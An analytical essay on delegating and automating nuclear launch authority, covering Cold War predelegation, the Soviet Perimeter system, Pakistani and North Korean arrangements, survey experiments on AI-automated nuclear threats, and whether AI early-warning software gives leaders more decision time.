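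Later presidents kept the arrangement. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) recounts that Lyndon Johnson approved updated instructions, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964. They provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible. When Johnson's advisers proposed changing the instructions in October 1968, the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the existing plan, "This was dangerous." Johnson agreed that commanders could make a limited response against the country responsible, and that they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

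Furtherance relied on people, not machines, to carry out its orders, but until 1968 it left those people little to decide. A general who followed the orders exactly would have attacked China for something the Soviet Union did. A person might still have refused or waited for better information, but that safeguard depends on instructions that leave room for judgment and on officers who use it.

Burr connects the change in 1968 to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. By then a full American strike could no longer destroy the Soviet arsenal, so it would have brought devastating retaliation. NATO had also moved away from an automatic nuclear response in 1967. The United States tightened its instructions while its nuclear advantage was shrinking, which is some evidence against the idea that less security always makes states take greater nuclear risks, though American forces could still retaliate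 after any attack. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents delegated launch authority in various circumstances until Reagan.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", in case an American nuclear attack killed its leaders or cut them off before they could order retaliation. Nicholas Thompson, in a 2009 Wired article that Horowitz cites, dates its entry into service to 1985. Most accounts, as summarized by Schwartz and Horowitz and by Horowitz, describe a sequence like this:

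1. Someone switches the system on, presumably during a crisis.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground vibration and air pressure watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks for a working link to the General Staff, the military's central command.
4. If nobody answers, the system treats the leadership as dead and passes launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
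5. Rockets that carry radio transmitters take off and broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces.

The sensors guard against different errors. An earthquake shakes the ground but doesn't produce a burst of radiation, and a leaking reactor doesn't produce a blast wave. The check on the link prevents the system from bypassing leaders who are still alive. The system uses rockets because a nuclear attack would probably destroy cables and radio masts on the ground.

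Accounts disagree about the crucial fourth step. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a system that automatically launches its command rocket and sends the firing order to all surviving land-based and submarine missiles. That would be automated launch. If officers in a bunker decide whether to launch, Perimeter is closer to predelegation, with a machine determining when their authority begins.

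Horowitz also notes disagreement about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. Much of the evidence comes from interviews in the early 1990s with people such as the retired general Andrian Danilevich and the missile specialist Viktor Surikov. People who worked on one part of a secret program may not have known the rest, and "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" may not always have meant the same design. The journalist David Hoffman gives a plausible account that reconciles these versions in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. He writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system, rejected it, and then built Perimeter with duty officers in the bunker. If that is right, the one government known to have seriously considered full automation still wanted a person to take the final step.

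In Thompson's article, Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, said the system was meant to prevent a mistaken launch. Without it, leaders who received an uncertain warning had a few minutes to choose between launching at once and risking death before they could retaliate. Perimeter let them switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow a real attack even if they were killed. If the warning was false, as it was when Soviet satellites reported American missiles in 1983, no bombs would explode and the system would not trigger a launch.

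The reasoning is partly sound, because a nuclear explosion at home is much easier to confirm than a missile launch on another continent. But waiting is safe only if enough missiles would survive the attack. Soviet leaders could wait because they had thousands of warheads, some on submarines and mobile launchers. A state with 20 missiles at known sites could not safely wait, because the attack might destroy them all.

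It is hard to tell how much this purpose mattered at the time. Yarynich had reason to present the system favorably, and the Soviet Union also kept the ability to launch on warning. The Soviet Union didn't announce Perimeter, and Western readers learned of it mainly through the work of the American analyst Bruce Blair in 1993. Leaders who wanted the system only for their own reassurance had no need to announce it, so the secrecy supports the account, but only weakly, because the Soviet military kept almost everything secret.

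Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect nuclear explosions, so the Soviet army could have collapsed in Germany without setting the system off. But a conventional war could still have made a mistaken launch more likely by cutting the link to the General Staff, which was one of the system's safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear explosion, the link has a 1 in 100 chance of being down, and the officers have a 1 in 2 chance of launching if both happen. If these are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 200,000. If conventional bombing has already cut the link, the chance is 1 in 2,000, a hundred times higher.

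### Pakistan's short-range missiles

Like NATO in the 1950s, Pakistan faces an opponent with a larger army, and some of Pakistan's main cities and roads are close to the Indian border. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India needed about three weeks to move its main armored forces into position, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and other governments time to intervene. Indian officers then developed an idea known as Cold Start. Smaller armored groups based nearer the border would attack within days and seize a strip of territory before Pakistan could prepare or other governments could intervene, but would stop short of what might provoke nuclear retaliation.

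In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometers that it says can carry a nuclear warhead. Khalid Kidwai, who had run the organization in charge of Pakistan's arsenal, said in Washington in 2015 that such weapons were meant to deter India from fighting a limited war. The threat to destroy Indian armor on the battlefield, possibly on Pakistani soil, was supposed to be more believable than a threat to destroy Delhi over the loss of a strip of desert.

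A short range makes a launcher hard to control from the capital. An armored column advancing at 5 kilometers an hour would take eight hours to get from the border to a Nasr launcher 40 kilometers behind it. In that time the launcher would have to fire or withdraw, while India attacked the roads and jammed the radios. Officially, Pakistan's National Command Authority keeps control of every weapon, including the short-range ones. Many outside analysts doubt it could keep that control once launchers had moved to the front. Public evidence can't settle the matter, because a state that had delegated launch authority for wartime would have good reason to deny it in peacetime.

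Eight hours is short for a government, but people would still have time to meet and decide if communications held. If they failed, an officer at the launcher could decide in minutes. A machine would save little time in either case, and it would have to distinguish a limited border attack from an invasion that threatened the country. APLN also describes Pakistan's early warning as weak, which would make it a poor basis for launch on warning or for an automated system.

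India sent no armor across the border in May 2025. Nasr may have helped deter a ground attack, but India had other reasons to avoid one, including cost and the risk of a long war. The fighting therefore didn't test whether Pakistan could keep central control of its short-range weapons.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea has the most explicit public rule. Article 3 of its nuclear forces law, adopted on September 8, 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole command and creates a body to assist him. If an attack by hostile forces puts the nuclear command system "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to the state news agency's text, quoted in Smith's Reuters article *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (2022). The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance" (Arms Control Association,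 *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*), and its targets would include the source of the attack and the enemy's command.

The law almost certainly reflects a fear of strikes on the North's leadership. South Korea has published a plan called "Kill Chain" to strike the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if an attack seems imminent. It has also published a separate plan for massive retaliation against the leadership. Kim named Kill Chain in his speech on the law. Smith also cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported in a book that the Trump administration privately updated plans for a decapitation strike during the tensions of 2017.

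Experts read "automatically" in two ways. Lee, in the APLN commentary, thinks interpreting the clause as delegation to commanders goes too far. He expects a system like Perimeter, which North Korea would probably try to build in the long term, depending on its technology. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment expected the process to rely on people. In an interview with Smith, he suggested that a senior party official might confirm Kim's death and thereby authorize the release of the weapons. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, he interpreted the clause as a warning that killing Kim, or cutting him off from his forces, would not prevent retaliation.

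The wording favors Panda's interpretation, at least for now. Perimeter's sensors had to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. North Korea's condition is that its command system is "in danger", which could cover a conventional missile heading for a bunker, a cyberattack, or troops approaching the capital. It would be very hard to build a sensor for such a broad condition, but an officer with a standing order could judge whether it had been met, though perhaps badly. North Korea's early warning is also weak, according to APLN.

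The loose wording is dangerous whoever applies it, because an American or South Korean strike on ordinary air defenses could look like an attack on nuclear command, and someone could carry out the order while Kim was still alive and able to decide. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, Jun Bong-geun of the Korean National Diplomatic Academy warns that these clauses increase the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. The law also requires the forces to be ready to launch in any circumstances, and Jun expects their safety systems to be inadequate.

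In May 2026 South Korea released the text of North Korea's revised constitution. Article 89 gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to "the state nuclear command organization", according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). The institute calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation and links it to fear of a decapitation strike. It adds that missiles dispersed to remote areas for survival may lose contact with central command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says Article 89 probably publicizes plans that had existed for years, and bases this in part on the 2022 law, which already implied them.

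Press coverage made the revision sound more mechanical. Fox News reported that North Korea would now require an automatic strike if an enemy assassinated Kim, but the provision it quoted nearly matches the clause from 2022. *North Korea's new constitution deepens split with Seoul* (Huh, 2026) quotes South Korean experts who emphasized that the constitution concentrates nuclear authority in Kim rather than delegating it. Concentration and delegation are compatible, because Kim alone decides while he is alive and in contact, and he may choose to pass that authority on. Article 89 makes it somewhat more likely that "automatically" meant a standing order to people.

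North Korea also has NATO's old problem. Its 2022 law permits nuclear use to end a protracted conventional war, according to Jun's comparison for APLN. In February 2026 North Korea displayed 50 new launchers for short-range rockets that can carry nuclear warheads. The political scientist Robert Kelly argues that if war isolated Pyongyang, Kim could use such weapons only by delegating authority to commanders at the front. He would then have to give officers the independence that his political system is built to prevent.

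### Which fear led to which remedy

| Case | Main fear | Measure | Who would decide to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and the United States, 1954–1968 | Being overrun in Europe, surprise nuclear attack, loss of the president | Forward-based weapons and predelegation | The president, or senior commanders if there was no time or contact |
| Soviet Union, Perimeter | Decapitation by nuclear attack | Sensors, transfer of authority, command rockets | Officers in a bunker, by most accounts |
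| Pakistan | A rapid armored invasion | Short-range nuclear missiles | Officially the National Command Authority |
| North Korea, 2022 and 2026 | Decapitation, possibly by conventional weapons | A law on "automatic" strikes and an option to delegate | Kim, or probably a successor or command body |

Fear of conventional defeat led NATO and Pakistan to put nuclear weapons near the front, but neither is known to have considered letting a machine fire them. Fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a state's leaders, led to more automatic arrangements, because a state can specify in advance what should happen if its leaders die. It is much harder to specify how badly a battle must be going before nuclear use makes sense.

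Three of the four cases involve passing launch authority to other people, or at least an option to do so, and Pakistan may have wartime plans that it doesn't admit to. Only Perimeter is known to have used machines to help decide when that authority should pass. None of the four is firmly documented to have automated the launch itself. Horowitz and colleagues expect that states will accept riskier automation if they doubt their ability to retaliate, and Perimeter partly supports this. But the Soviet arsenal was huge, and outsiders know of no similar system in states with smaller, more vulnerable arsenals.

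Governments may have relied on people because they preferred them to machines, or because they had no choice. In 1957 no computer could have assessed an attack on Europe, so Eisenhower's decision to rely on generals is weak evidence of what he would have done with modern software. The Soviet case is better evidence because the technology for a simple automatic system existed. So is the American case after about 1970, when the United States could have built something like Perimeter but relied on human commanders. Cost may explain some of the rest. North Korea can change a law or appoint a deputy much more easily than it can build a network of sensors that would survive an American attack.

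Four cases can't support a general rule, and these four aren't independent. Pakistani officers studied NATO's experience, and North Korea could draw on both American and Soviet precedents when it wrote its law. All four also involve states that acted on their fear. China kept a small, vulnerable arsenal at low readiness for decades without adopting any comparable system that outsiders know of, which suggests that some states tolerate the danger.

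Nobody has started a nuclear war through predelegation or Perimeter, but this record is subject to survivorship bias, because if someone had, there might be few historians left to compare the cases. A clean record over a short period is also weak evidence of safety. About 11 years passed between Eisenhower's broad authorization in 1957 and Johnson's change in 1968, and a system with a 24 percent chance of causing a disaster each year would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 11 years without one (0.76 to the 11th power). The true risk was surely much lower, but the absence of disaster can't establish that. The predelegation instructions were also never used in the situation they were meant for, a major attack in which the president was out of reach.

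Secrecy limits the comparison even more. Eisenhower's broad authorization dates from 1957, scholars first mentioned it in print in the early 1980s, and the implementing instructions became public in 2001 with parts still missing. In 2012 Burr wrote that the public still did not know whether American predelegation survived in some form. If a nuclear-armed state had automated part of its launch process ten years ago, outsiders might not learn of it for decades. States also have an incentive to publicize some arrangements and hide others. North Korea wants its enemies to believe that it would strike automatically, whether or not that is true, and Pakistan wants the world to believe that its short-range weapons are under tight control.

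## Automated launch as a threat by the losing side

A state may want automated launch even if it is sure it could retaliate. Even with submarines that nobody can find and leaders in deep bunkers, it may be unable to convince an opponent that it would use nuclear weapons first. This is a serious problem for a government losing a conventional war to another nuclear power. It can threaten a nuclear strike unless the opponent stops, but the opponent could strike back, which would be far worse than losing the war. Skeptics of nuclear coercion consider this a nearly decisive objection to such threats. Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* argues that carrying one out would almost never be worth the consequences, so opponents have good reason to doubt it.

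### Brinkmanship and the game of chicken

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this in the 1960s. A leader can't believably threaten to start a suicidal war on purpose, but can believably threaten to keep raising the risk of one until the other side gives way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and the general practice is known as brinkmanship.

Suppose a leader counts the loss of a province as 10 and a nuclear war as 1,000. The leader would never choose nuclear war to save the province. But if staying in the crisis for another day carries a 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war, the expected loss from staying is 5. The leader should stay if there is an 80 percent chance that the opponent will give up the province that day, because the expected gain is 8. An opponent that fears nuclear war just as much but values the province at only 4 should back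 down, because the expected loss from staying is greater than the value of the province.

Political scientists often compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Giving up a choice can therefore win the game. This fails if the other driver doesn't see the wheel thrown out, sees it too late, or has just thrown out their own.

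Schelling's theory does not explain where the element of chance comes from, since somebody still has to decide to fire. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, trace it to accidents, leaders' self-control, and their control of others. The usual ways of tying a leader's hands, such as public threats, high alert and predelegation, all leave the final step to a person who can refuse.

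### What a machine would change

Automated launch comes closer to throwing out the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a computer doesn't take into account whether a launch is irrational or ruinous unless someone has programmed it to. The leader also decides earlier, when switching on the system. Firing a nuclear weapon at a nuclear power means near-certain disaster, while switching on the system only creates a risk of disaster, so an opponent may find it easier to believe that a leader would switch it on.

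The machine needs a trigger that its sensors can recognize. "NATO aircraft have attacked our forces" might work, but "our army is about to collapse" would not, for the same reasons that NATO and Pakistan relied on people. The opponent can also infer from a precise trigger what it can safely do. If the rule covers only missiles and aircraft, the opponent can attack with infantry and artillery instead. A broader rule would close that gap, but innocent events would set it off more often.

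Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* notes that automatic triggers make inadvertent use more likely. But Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might help the state making the threat, because it could frighten the target into backing down. This only makes sense if backing down reduces the danger, and the target gains less by backing down if the machine might still misfire afterward.

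### Why a losing leader might want one

In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz say that leaders who are losing on the battlefield may need to "gamble for resurrection". Political scientists use the phrase for leaders who would lose power or their lives if defeated, and so take a risk that is bad for their country. The leader in the earlier example, who counted defeat as 10 and nuclear war as 1,000, should accept at most a 1 percent risk of nuclear war to avoid defeat. A dictator who expects to be overthrown might count defeat as 500 and accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

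Such a leader may not need a machine, though, because opponents can see the desperation too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies at one point put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The agencies were assuming ordinary human control. A machine would add more to a threat over smaller stakes, where nobody expects a leader to choose nuclear war, but opponents would also be less likely to believe that a leader had switched on such a dangerous system for so little. Automation therefore seems most useful in a war that matters a great deal to the leader, but not so much that the opponent already expects nuclear use.

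A losing state has some reason to look for something stronger than an ordinary nuclear threat. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new situation. India fought back, and skeptics consider this a failed case of nuclear blackmail. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) examined claims that Russian leaders made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. It concluded that most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the operational status of Russia's nuclear forces. A leader who had made such threats would need some way to show that the next one was different.

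### The experiments

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia's war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain has promised to defend as a fellow member of NATO. Respondents read up to three versions of Putin's threat:

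- **Ambiguous:** Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and adds that Russian radars and satellites could detect them. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit:** He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is doing either.
- **Automated:** He makes the same nuclear threat and announces that Russia's AI systems will carry it out automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

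In the explicit and automated versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support Britain crossing it.

In Study 1, run in September 2023, 800 members of the public read the ambiguous version and then either the explicit or the automated one. The automated group put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the explicit group did. They were also more willing to back down, with 20 percent strongly opposed to crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the explicit group. Even so, 42 to 47 percent of respondents supported crossing it.

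Study 1 stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision, although a real system might well include an override. Study 2, conducted in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public, dropped that sentence and its counterpart in the explicit version. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable. Their willingness to back down moved in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

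Study 3, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Each MP read both nuclear threats, in random order. This makes an effect easier to detect in a small sample, but it also helps respondents guess what the researchers are comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological research suggesting that this rarely distorts results. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net shift of about 10 people. But they did not find the automated threat more believable.

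| | Study 1: public | Study 2: public | Study 3: MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Wording of automated threat | Computer has the final say | Milder | Milder |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No (39.1 vs. 38.5 percent) |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
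| Did it make a mistaken launch seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2 vs. 26.3 percent) |

The August 2026 article gives a slightly different figure for the public. It reports that automation made people "over 13 percentage points" more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. The main text of the research paper puts that increase at 12.3 points and uses "over thirteen" for the fear of a mistaken launch in Study 1. The article may be quoting Study 2, since it mentions a sample of over 1,000 people, or it may have used the figure for mistaken launches. The difference hardly affects the argument. It matters more that the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, because MPs are closer to the people who would make the decision.

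Naming nuclear weapons, which a leader can do without building an automated launch system, made a clearer difference to the MPs' estimates than automation did. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3 percent after the ambiguous warning, 38.5 percent after the explicit threat and 39.1 percent after the automated one.

### Why automation made people back down

In Schwartz and Horowitz's theory, a machine deters by making punishment more certain if the target crosses the line. The target should therefore compare the risk of nuclear use if it crosses with the risk if it doesn't. For the MPs, crossing the line added about 12 points of risk when Putin was in control (38.5 minus 26.3) and about 11 points when the machine was (39.1 minus 28.2). The small decrease could easily be noise, but there is no sign that MPs had a stronger reason to stay behind the line when the machine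 was in control.

The public's answers in Study 1 have the same problem. Automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by a little over 13 points if it didn't. People thought automation made nuclear use more likely whatever NATO did, so it didn't add to the extra risk they saw in crossing the line. They may have expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way, which would make backing down sensible, but that wasn't part of the scenario.

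Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations for the MPs' answers. Nobody can bargain with a computer, so MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when one was in charge and chosen the safer course. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving way to an unprecedented machine than to a familiar kind of threat. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

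The result could also be partly luck. If automation had no effect on MPs' support for backing down, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. But Schwartz and Horowitz compared the two threats on three measures. If automation affected none of them, and the measures were independent, at least one result this strong would appear about 6 percent of the time (1 − 0.98³). The public's answers in Study 1 make luck less likely, although Study 2 adds little support on this measure.

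Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest". They also found that automation did Russia little extra political harm. In Study 1, it did not significantly increase respondents' sense of threat, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. But the explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion in those directions compared with the ambiguous one, so automation may have had little room to push it further.

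### From the target's reaction to the leader's choice

All the respondents were in a country facing the threat. Their answers show what a leader might gain from automation, which is the deterrence term in the decision model, but not whether a leader would accept the downsides. To study that choice directly, researchers would have to ask officials to play the losing leader and choose among automated launch, an ordinary nuclear threat, predelegation and a negotiated defeat.

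NATO's response would also depend heavily on the American president, whose advisers might know better than most British MPs what a Russian early-warning system can do. But a threat could succeed without changing the president's mind if it divided the allies.

Schwartz and Horowitz regard the scenario as a fair test. Britain's own nuclear weapons, its promise to defend Estonia and Russia's unfulfilled threats over Ukraine should make respondents harder to frighten, while Russia's experience with Perimeter and its willingness to bear huge losses in Ukraine should have the opposite effect. But in the scenario Russia has just invaded a small neighbor and wants to keep others out. It isn't losing, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about a government trying to stop its own defeat.

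### Proving that the machine is on

In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the automated launch system was on. A real opponent would have to work out whether it was on, and the state making the threat would find it very hard to help the opponent do so.

Showing the opponent the source code would be the most direct proof, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to do so, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if a state did, the code it showed might not be the code it was running, and a hidden override might be outside the code, perhaps in a switch on the communications line. A public test would show that the system could work, but not that it was on during a crisis. Proof that reveals more about how the system works also gives the opponent a better chance of disabling it.

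A leader's statement that launch is automated would also be weak evidence that it is. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that states lack shared definitions of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human control". A leader could call a system fully automated when an officer could still cancel the launch, and the statement might be true by that country's definition. Switching on software also would not necessarily produce the visible changes, such as bombers on alert or submarines leaving port, that analysts use to separate serious nuclear threats from talk.

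Leaders are tempted to bluff because it is so difficult to prove that the system is on. The more often leaders would bluff, the less an announcement should change an opponent's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opponent initially sees a 2 percent chance that the system is on. If the opponent crossed the line, a machine would fire with 90 percent probability and a human leader with 10 percent, so crossing carries an overall launch risk of about 12 percent. Now the leader announces that the system is on, as any leader who had really switched it on would do.

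| What the opponent assumes | Belief that the system is on | Risk of nuclear use if it crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 2 percent | 12 percent |
| Announcement, and 20 percent of leaders without such a system would bluff | 9 percent | 17 percent |
| Announcement, and 2 percent would bluff | 51 percent | 50 percent |
| Intelligence confirms the system | 100 percent | 90 percent |

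Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim can work without being certain, and the table partly supports this. Even an announcement that the opponent mostly disbelieves raises the risk from 12 to 17 percent. They also write that their survey results suggest this, but that overstates the results. Respondents in the explicit and automated groups read that intelligence had confirmed the threat, so the experiments correspond to the last row and don't measure how people react to an unproven claim.

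A leader could make the claim more believable in other ways. Schwartz and Horowitz mention public statements, which put the leader's reputation at stake, and private messages to the target government. A leader known to distrust the army might also seem more likely to prefer a machine. Recent progress in AI has made it easy to believe that a state could build such a system, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the state would dare to switch it on.

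Reputation is a weak guarantee that a losing leader who announces automated launch is telling the truth. Schwartz and Horowitz say that a leader caught bluffing will find it harder to convince anyone next time, which should discourage lies. But a leader who is about to lose a war, and perhaps power, has little reason to worry about next time. Opponents should therefore be most suspicious of the announcement when it comes from leaders with the strongest motive to automate.

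Spies or intercepted messages might reveal whether an automated launch system is real. But a state that wants its opponent to believe in the system would want spies to find evidence of it, and could plant some. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it offers no precedent for solving this problem.

### Coercion in a fast war

None of the experiments varied the speed of the conventional war. Respondents weren't told that Russia might lose in days rather than months, or that AI had sped up the fighting. The results therefore don't directly show whether faster war makes leaders more likely to automate launch. If AI helps one side win sooner, the other side may become desperate sooner, but any other cause of a quick defeat could have the same effect.

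Faster wars could make automated threats less useful. The target needs time to decide whether to believe the threat, consult its allies and order its forces to stop. If that takes three days, a leader who announces an automated launch system on the second day of a four-day war will get an answer after the war is over. A state that expected to lose quickly would do better to announce the system in peacetime, when it would have time to persuade others that it was real. But it would then have to either live with the risk of a mistaken launch for longer or promise to switch the system on later.

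A fast war would also make the red line harder to obey. Aircraft might already be on their way when the threat arrived. A targeting staff that handles hundreds of targets a day would have to ensure that no strike crossed the line, using maps and intelligence that might be out of date. One mistake could trigger an automated launch even though the threatened side's leaders had decided to give in.

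## Whether AI gives leaders more or less time to decide

AI could give leaders more time to decide, although the argument about speed depends on it giving them less. Decision time starts when leaders learn of a danger, so software that detects a missile sooner or sorts the data faster would let them start thinking earlier. It ends at the last moment when they can still act. Communications that can survive an attack make that moment later, because leaders don't have to send the order before the attack hits.

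Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, but Horowitz argues that recognizing a launch sooner could "buy back time" for careful thought. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that leaders could use the time to de-escalate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how detection software might work. The software could judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, and compare its heat signature with those of earlier launches. It could also look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor, which would be useful because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

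A clearer view of the opponent might help too, for example by showing that its bombers are still parked and its missile crews are following their normal routine. But it can also alarm people. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, and parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended not responding. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes a declassified review by a presidential advisory board that called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Perroots didn't know how worried Moscow was. If he had seen the Soviet alert more clearly without understanding the reason for it, he might have raised American readiness, which could have confirmed Soviet fears.

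### Three minutes in a 30-minute flight

The following timeline is for a president who wants to launch land-based missiles before an incoming missile lands. The numbers are invented, except for the time to send the order (about one minute) and launch the missiles (about two minutes), which follows Blair's estimates.

| Step | Minutes now | Minutes with faster assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
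| Staff assess the warning | 9 | 6 |
| Officials hold a conference and brief the president | 5 | 5 |
| The president decides | 8 | 11 |
| The order goes out and missiles launch | 3 | 3 |
| The missiles get clear of their bases | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

Saving three minutes on assessment gives the president 11 minutes to decide instead of eight. That is enough extra time to ask whether the radar and satellite data match, or to hear an adviser object, but probably not to reach the other side's leader and have a useful conversation.

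Even these three minutes may be hard to save. Ground radars can't see a missile until it rises above their horizon. Suppose that happens at minute 8. US practice requires staff to wait for both satellite and radar data, so however fast the software is, they would finish at minute 8 at the earliest instead of minute 10, saving two minutes. To save all three, they would have to call the conference based on satellite data alone, and more false alarms would reach the president.

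Sankaran doubts that AI would give leaders much more time. Satellites already detect a launch within seconds, and the system already automates much of the analysis, so AI might add only small improvements. Sankaran also notes that some missiles could arrive in as little as eight minutes. In the example above, detection takes one minute and launching and getting clear take seven, so the president would have no time to decide even if assessment were instantaneous.

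A president can gain far more time by not having to launch on warning. Shanahan points out that launch on warning may leave only minutes, while leaders may have days or weeks in other situations. A president who is confident that submarines could retaliate tomorrow, and that the order would reach them, doesn't need to decide within eight or 11 minutes. Software that reroutes messages around damaged lines could therefore give a president much more time than software that recognizes missiles.

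### The same software in a conventional war

In a conventional war, leaders usually have more time but a harder question to answer. They know they are under attack and have to judge whether the attack is aimed at their nuclear forces. Software could help by plotting hundreds of strike reports in minutes instead of hours. Leaders might then see that nearly all the strikes lie along a route for enemy bombers and that none has hit a missile base.

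But even a perfect list of the damage may not reveal the enemy's purpose. If the enemy would destroy the same eight radars either to clear a path for its bombers or to blind the country before a disarming strike, their loss doesn't show which it is planning. Only attacks on targets that belong to just one of these plans, such as missile submarines on patrol, would help. Agahi similarly argues that AI may detect a missile launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether the threat is real. By one official's account, Pakistan's officers had 30 to 45 seconds to judge the missile heading for Nur Khan. With better software, they might have learned its point of impact sooner, but they still wouldn't have known what kind of warhead it carried.

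The enemy can also shorten the time available. A missile's flight time is roughly fixed after launch, but an attacker with faster targeting can destroy in two days what would once have taken ten. Even if software saves the defender six hours of analysis, the defender still has much less time than before.

AI could be more useful before a war starts. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by Leo Keay, proposes using language models to map many ways a crisis might escalate, without expecting them to predict which one will happen. Leaders who had studied such maps would have less to work out in a crisis. Analysts would also have time to check the results. Presenters at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) were less concerned about AI outputs of this kind than about outputs designed for rapid decisions that nobody could check.

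### Training on false alarms

Developers have to train warning software on simulated attacks, but they have plenty of real false alarms, since US systems produced more than 20,000 in eight years.

Sankaran's proposal uses this difference well. The software would learn from past false alarms and look for evidence that a new warning is false, which would give leaders a reason for restraint when almost everything else suggested an attack. This seems like a better use of AI than faster detection, at least for a state with secure submarines. That state could still retaliate if the software wrongly dismissed a real attack, while a state that depended on launching before impact might lose its missiles.

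Software of this kind would do worse with a false alarm with a new cause. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction, not an attack. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered as missile exhaust. Petrov later said the satellites had shown the launch "with the highest degree of certainty", but he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

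A faster computer with the same flaw would have produced the same false warning sooner. Petrov doubted the warning because of how he expected a nuclear war to begin, not because of the sensor data. Modern software could include a rule to doubt warnings of small attacks, but someone would have to think of it beforehand, and an enemy that knew the rule could begin with a small attack. Petrov also may not have prevented a war, since his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

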